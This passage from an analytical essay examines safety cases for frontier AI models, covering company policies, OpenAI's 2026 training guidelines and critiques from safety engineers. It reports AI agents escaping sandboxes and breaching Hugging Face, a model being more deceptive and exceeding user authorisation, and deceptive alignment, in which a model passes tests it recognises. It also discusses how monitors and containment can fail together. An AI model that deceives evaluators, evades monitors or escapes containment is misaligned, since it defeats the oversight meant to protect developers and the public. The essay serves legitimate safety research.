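The proposed study has one main intermediate outcome, so it could not show that increasing one benefit had reduced another. Researchers could extend it by changing one feature of the taxiing safety case and measuring at least two benefits in the same teams. The table gives some possible pairs.

| Change | Measure that should improve | Measure that could get worse |
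|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the argument in formal logic | Planted gaps in the reasoning that assessors find | Questions about the system's limits that operators answer correctly |
| Software drafts the argument | Working days needed for a complete draft | Causes of a hazard that engineers can explain without the document |
| Writers aim for approval by a set date | Sound systems that assessors accept | Planted hazards that the writers find |
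| Engineers sign every open doubt | Decisions that an investigator can trace to a person | Doubts that engineers record, compared with those they mention in confidential interviews |

Comparing existing companies would be misleading, because a company with excellent engineers may both write clearer cases and find more hazards. The two benefits would then rise together across companies even if pursuing one harmed the other within each. The researcher therefore has to choose at random which teams make the change.

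Adding time as a second variable would help show why a benefit was lost. Suppose 40 teams each receive a simplified taxiing system with ten planted hazards. Half the teams write a safety case for their own use, and half write one to win approval. In each half, ten teams get two days and ten get four.

Suppose the teams that want approval find four hazards in two days, while the others find six. If both kinds of team find seven when they have four days, the two aims were only competing for time. If the gap is just as wide after four days, the aims may be incompatible for writers who have to serve both. The researcher could then have a separate team look for faults and see whether dividing the work closes the gap.

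With three engineers in each team, this experiment would take 360 working days, and ten teams per group could detect only a large difference. Graydon and Holloway warn that it would be hard to find volunteers with enough time to write even one full-scale safety argument. They suggest that companies lend employees to experiments, much as companies let employees review technical papers, and that a trusted intermediary anonymise company data. Shorter studies look more practical. Labunets and colleagues recruited 61 professionals, with an average of nine years' experience, for an online experiment on how well people understand different presentations of security risks. A similar number of assessors could search a short safety case for planted flaws.

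As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the comparison that Habli and colleagues proposed, or any controlled study of whether improving one benefit of a safety case harms another. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues, who recommend safety cases for frontier AI, described the evidence that they work as scarce and difficult to produce. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies and concludes that AI safety case construction is still at a formative stage. Many of the approaches it covers do not specify whether evidence must be independent, recent or reproducible, which would make their results hard to compare.

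Habli and colleagues think researchers have neglected case studies in real companies, which they consider more feasible than experiments. A researcher who spent a year with the shuttle's engineers could record what they changed after each draft of the safety case and ask them why. But with only one shuttle, the researcher could not be sure which changes the engineers would have made without the safety case.

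## What safety cases for frontier AI models have done so far

Frontier AI developers began using safety cases without waiting for controlled studies. Since 2024, researchers have published many sketches of safety cases, and several companies have promised to write them. Far fewer documents contain a safety argument about a model that people use. Whether or not it was called a safety case, a document could have informed a decision only if it was about a particular model and managers had it before they decided.

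### How the 2024 papers structure a case

Clymer and colleagues divide the work of writing a safety case into six steps. Suppose a company wants to let a model write and run code on the company's own computers. The safety case's writers first define the whole system, including the model, the software around it and the people who supervise it. They then specify the outcomes the company can't accept, such as the model copying itself to an outside server. Next they justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that only employees can give the model instructions. They then divide the system into parts, assess the risk from each, and assess how the parts could cause harm together. The last step matters because a thousand copies of the model might cooperate to do something that no single copy could.

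Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch, the objective is the limit, described earlier, on the chance of a mass-casualty event. The scope covers a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use, and an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer must write a new case once further training uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the original run. The evidence includes a consultation with experts on where to set the capability limits, the test results with the code that produced them, and a report by outside testers. Like Weinstock, they want the argument to explain why passing the tests means the risk is acceptable, not just list the tests the developer ran. They do not claim that such a case would be sound, even for the models of 2024.

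### Sketches and company policies

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Its researchers wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and helped write a sketch of a case based on control measures. The control sketch is about a hypothetical AI agent that works inside a company and might try to send secret data out. A team of testers makes the agent try as hard as it can to do this, and the company measures how often its safeguards fail. The argument then needs three claims:

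- The testers got the agent to use its full ability.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test.
- The company extrapolated cautiously from the results.

These documents show other researchers where an argument needs support, but no company had to decide anything about the imaginary agent.

Some AI companies have written safety cases into their policies. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 required a governance body to find a safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached one of the company's critical capability levels. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, names three internal councils that may review DeepMind's response when a model triggers an alert. It also quotes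 Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

OpenAI used different terms. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept or reject them. Models that reach the highest risk level, "Critical", need safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a governance framework for new legal requirements. The announcement listed risk assessment, incident response and input from outside experts, but did not mention safety cases (OpenAI, 2026).

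METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient. A safety case could help managers judge whether a model has met such a condition, but a policy can't guarantee that they will write a candid one.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes it as based on flexibility and strong arguments. Every three to six months, the company is to publish a Risk Report with its threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. It should be candid in these reports about a model's total risk, even where competitors' models already pose the same risk. Anthropic also says it will work towards comprehensive public review by outsiders.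 But it can change the policy at any time, so Mowshowitz reads it as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

Buhl and colleagues presented this kind of flexibility as an advantage, but outsiders can more easily tell when a company has broken a fixed rule than when it has accepted a weak argument.

### Arguments about real models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards that its policy reserved for such models, and published a report explaining why it considered them adequate. Anthropic did not call this a safety case, but it followed the sequence that Clymer and colleagues had described, in which a developer that cannot argue that its model is incapable argues instead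 that its safeguards are sufficient. This is probably the best public example of a developer changing what it did because of a gap in its safety argument.

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work or escape their control. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. An internal team and METR both reviewed the report. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but questioned parts of the reasoning. The report covered real models, and outsiders could read the criticism alongside it. However, Anthropic wrote the report as practice, months after releasing Claude Opus 4, so it can't have informed that release.

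Google DeepMind researchers built 16 tests in 2025 for a safety case that a model is incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developer. Five measured whether a model could evade oversight, and eleven whether it could reason about itself and its situation. None of the models they tested did well enough to cause concern. The researchers argued that a model that fails such tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. But models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence about the ones companies were training in late 2026.

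### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Most of this work was about releasing a finished model. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) on models it meant to deploy. It delayed its largest planned run for longer, until smaller experiments produced more evidence that the model was behaving as intended. This delay resembled a decision based on a safety case, but OpenAI had not yet published guidelines for writing safety cases.

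In September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It expects it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in new and complex ways each time they become more capable.

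The documentation has to cover three kinds of protection. One of these, *alignment training*, is meant to make the model behave as intended. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes software and manual checks for flawed tasks that let a model earn a high score by cheating. Developers should also track whether the model recognises tests, and set limits above which they block it. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that learns to please a grader could also learn to hide its intentions from monitors.

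*Containment* keeps the model inside an isolated environment. OpenAI looks for gaps in that environment by attacking it with versions of the model itself. Developers also keep unalterable records of what agents do. *Monitoring* has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour during the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

A structured argument has to show how protections such as a sandbox and a monitor work together. Suppose a model escapes the sandbox in one run in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 10,000. But if a model clever enough to escape can also evade the monitor half the time, the figure is one run in 200, 50 times higher. A manager who received separate reports on the sandbox and the monitor could easily overlook this dependence.

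Bu Shuqing describes the review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. After the training team finishes the case, another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk, and the team must respond. The research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The board's safety and security committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Senior managers of the run are accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

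These arrangements address several of the faults in the Nimrod safety case. Someone has to look for errors, the writers have to respond, and the people who approve the case are personally responsible for it. But the Nimrod's independent adviser approved work without reading the reports, and a veto offers no more protection if its holder has no time to read the case before a run is due to start. Performance reviews could also discourage managers from classifying an incident as serious.

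The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not earlier training or deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz considers them far better than existing practice but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He would also count an escape attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, and would give some technical staff and the board a veto.

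### What has followed

News that OpenAI would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, came out at the same time as the guidelines. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Safety evidence changed this decision, but nobody has reported that a safety case did, and the poor test results might well have been enough without one.

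OpenAI has published more about monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company ran records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the system would catch future escapes, because OpenAI improved it with that incident in mind. Kane and colleagues made the same objection to developers who fix a self-driving car and then repeat the old tests.

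The September escape was a better test because it was new. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In a safety case, it would support the claim about monitoring but refute the claim that containment was reliable. The developer would have to decide whether monitoring alone could justify restarting the run.

On 18 November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said these requirements slowed its releases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. This account is first-hand evidence that the process exists, but OpenAI has an interest in appearing careful, and the account does not identify any safety-case claim that failed or any run that a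 reviewer vetoed.

By December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wanted a similar requirement for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed set capability thresholds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories can't easily compare their scores, and that the measure doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

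### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. The 2024 papers justify the approach partly by its use in other industries, a precedent that Feakins and colleagues consider irrelevant unless AI developers adopt those industries' techniques.

Feakins and colleagues mainly complain that AI safety cases start too late, and they want them to begin before training. Developers mostly start with a finished model and argue that tests have found nothing dangerous. Aerospace engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the tests are only one part of the argument. An AI safety case begun before training could cover whether to change the training data or methods to limit the model's weapons-related capabilities, or whether to use a new design that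 performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while people are watching but has other goals, makes this complaint more serious. Suppose a well-behaved model passes 95% of tests. A deceptive one also passes 95% of the tests it recognises, but only 20% of those it does not. If it recognises nine tests in ten, its overall pass rate is

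0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875

A pass is then only about 1.09 times as likely from a well-behaved model as from a deceptive one (0.95 / 0.875), so the developer learns almost nothing from it. If the deceptive model recognised only one test in ten, its pass rate would be 0.275 and the ratio about 3.5. How strong the evidence from a pass is therefore depends on how the model came to behave as it does and how well it detects tests. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer would want evidence from training as well as from the finished model.

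Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. AISI's cyber template uses evidence to directly support a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. If the tests resemble known attacks, a model could fail them all and still be capable of a new kind, so the writer has to explain why failure rules this out. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They reject other researchers' suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, since more capable models may need a careful organisation even more.

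Feakins and colleagues propose an alternative that reworks existing sketches into a case about two hazardous events, deceptive alignment and CBRN capability. It follows the usual risk assessment in safety engineering, in which engineers identify hazardous events, assess and control their risks, decide what level is acceptable, and record the results. For CBRN capability, the developer would have to consider what it could remove or restrict during training before asking whether a filter on the finished model was good enough. Feakins and colleagues describe the argument as basic. It illustrates how AI researchers could use the older method, but it cannot show whether the method would have detected a deceptive model.

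Other critics reject safety cases more broadly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues read a British military standard as requiring only one compelling case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues answer that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development, and that military safety work continues until a system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues are right about what the standards require, but the Nimrod's safety case was close to what Bowen and colleagues describe, so the criticism also applies to some traditional practice.

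A defender of the AI cases could reply that Clymer and colleagues chose to write about deployment decisions and said that others could adapt their framework to training. OpenAI's guidelines now do this, which partly answers the complaint, but they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the stages before and after it.

Comparing AI models with engines is also of limited help, because engineers can calculate much of an engine's behaviour from its materials and design, while AI developers can't calculate from the training data whether a model will deceive people. Developers may depend on tests of the finished model because they have little other evidence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

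The 2024 papers also give reasons for safety cases that would hold even if no other industry had used them, such as explaining test results to managers who don't know the system well. It is also unclear how much AI developers lose by departing from established practice, since in 2020 Habli, one of the three critics, found little good evidence for its benefits.

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Feakins and colleagues object to the suggestion that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases and British officials rejected them. But Clymer and colleagues used the term for a document arguing that a system is too dangerous, much like OpenAI's dissent report. Feakins and colleagues also think that turning safety cases into hard standards removes the flexibility that justifies them. UL 4600, the standard for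 self-driving vehicles, is a partial counterexample, since it requires a safety case to cover particular topics but leaves the argument to the developer.

These replies answer the other complaints better than they answer the complaint about timing. Even if developers can't predict a model's behaviour from training choices, they can record those choices, consider alternatives and look for problems while changes are still easy to make. The appeal to established practice is less convincing, because the safety engineers have yet to show that their methods would work on a model that can detect when it is being tested.

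### Two broader methods

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), another paper from York, comes closer to what Feakins and colleagues want. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument considers safety together with ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the social, ethical and technical parts so that readers can trace who is responsible for what. A grounded one follows established safety practice, which includes considering context and putting in effort proportionate to the risk.

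Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to summarise patients' notes for doctors. Under the BIG approach, the hospital and developer would ask how an omission could harm a patient, whether the summaries are worse for some groups, and who checks them. They would also examine the model's general abilities, since it might do something dangerous that a narrower program couldn't. The approach suits people who want safety cases to help engineers think and to record accountability. But it takes a lot of work, and it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model with millions of users because the developer doesn't know every context it is used in.

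*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates and classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that a safety case may contain. For example, a claim may be about a model's capabilities, an argument may compare the model with an existing system, and evidence may come from tests, experts, field data or analysis of the model's internal workings. Some templates are for problems that rarely arose in older safety cases, such as frequent model updates and tasks with no agreed correct answer.

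If a supplier updated the model that a hospital uses to summarize notes, the hospital could use a safety case template to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. It would run both versions on the same notes, have doctors compare the summaries without knowing which version wrote them, and keep the old version if the new one missed more. The template would make the safety case quicker to update. It would also help communication, because reviewers would find the same structure in every case and a regulator could compare cases from different companies.

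Using a template skips some of the thinking that goes into working out an argument. Someone who filled in the comparison could confirm that the new model omits no more allergies than the old one without asking whether three omissions a week were acceptable. Someone using the BIG approach is more likely to ask that question, but a hospital that gets an update every month may not have time to answer it from scratch. The hospital could do the broad analysis once and use templates for the updates, as long as someone decides when an update is large enough to reopen the analysis.

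### Which benefits have appeared, and where they collided

The table compares the main documents by what they are about and what they are known to have changed.

| Document | Subject | Known effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch by Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | A hypothetical model | None intended |
| AISI template and control sketch, 2024–25 | Hypothetical systems | None intended |
| Anthropic's report on safeguards, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Supported its release with stricter safeguards |
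| Google DeepMind's tests for scheming, 2025 | Real models of the time | None made public |
| Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, October 2025 | Models already in use | Too late for the release of Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Training runs | OpenAI says that its new requirements slow releases |

The best-supported benefit is a research agenda. Safety case sketches have given researchers specific claims to test, and Feakins and colleagues note that two prominent international reports on AI safety use the definitions in the 2024 papers. Proponents do not usually mention this benefit to regulators or worried customers.

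Progress on clearer thresholds is mixed. OpenAI's proposals would tie a demonstration of safety to a level of capability, but laboratories don't yet have a comparable measure of capability. Anthropic's policy now relies more on argument and less on fixed commitments. No developer has published the full argument Buhl and colleagues asked for, which would start from a stated limit on deaths and work out the score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

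Outside scrutiny has increased, though companies control much of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says that Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It adds that another organisation, Transluce, will see safety case documentation when it assesses OpenAI's alignment tests. Outsiders will therefore be able to challenge particular claims before a model is released to the public.

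Secrecy limits this scrutiny. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It can't ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI also chooses which of its staff Apollo may speak to. Altman had promised assessors the kind of access employees have, and Mowshowitz thinks these terms fall well short of that. None of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

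In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the first author of the control safety case sketch. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly, while OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Whoever is right, an employee who has to write a dissent report now has reason to wonder how much of it an outside assessor is allowed to see.

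Pressure to meet release dates has also limited review. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned executives months before the July incident that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to meet release dates. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. The vetoes in its guidelines might now give such warnings more weight, but only if the people with veto power are willing to miss a release date.

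Outside reviewers also run short of time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More open records would not have helped these reviewers much unless they also had more time to read them.

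OpenAI's opponents have already used its candour against it in court. Florida's attorney general relied on the company's own admissions that it does not fully understand its product and that the technology could threaten humanity when he asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT (quoted in Mowshowitz). California's attorney general has also sued, over what he counts as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's guidelines require it to publish its findings after a serious incident and to record dissent before a run begins, which could give its opponents more material of this kind.
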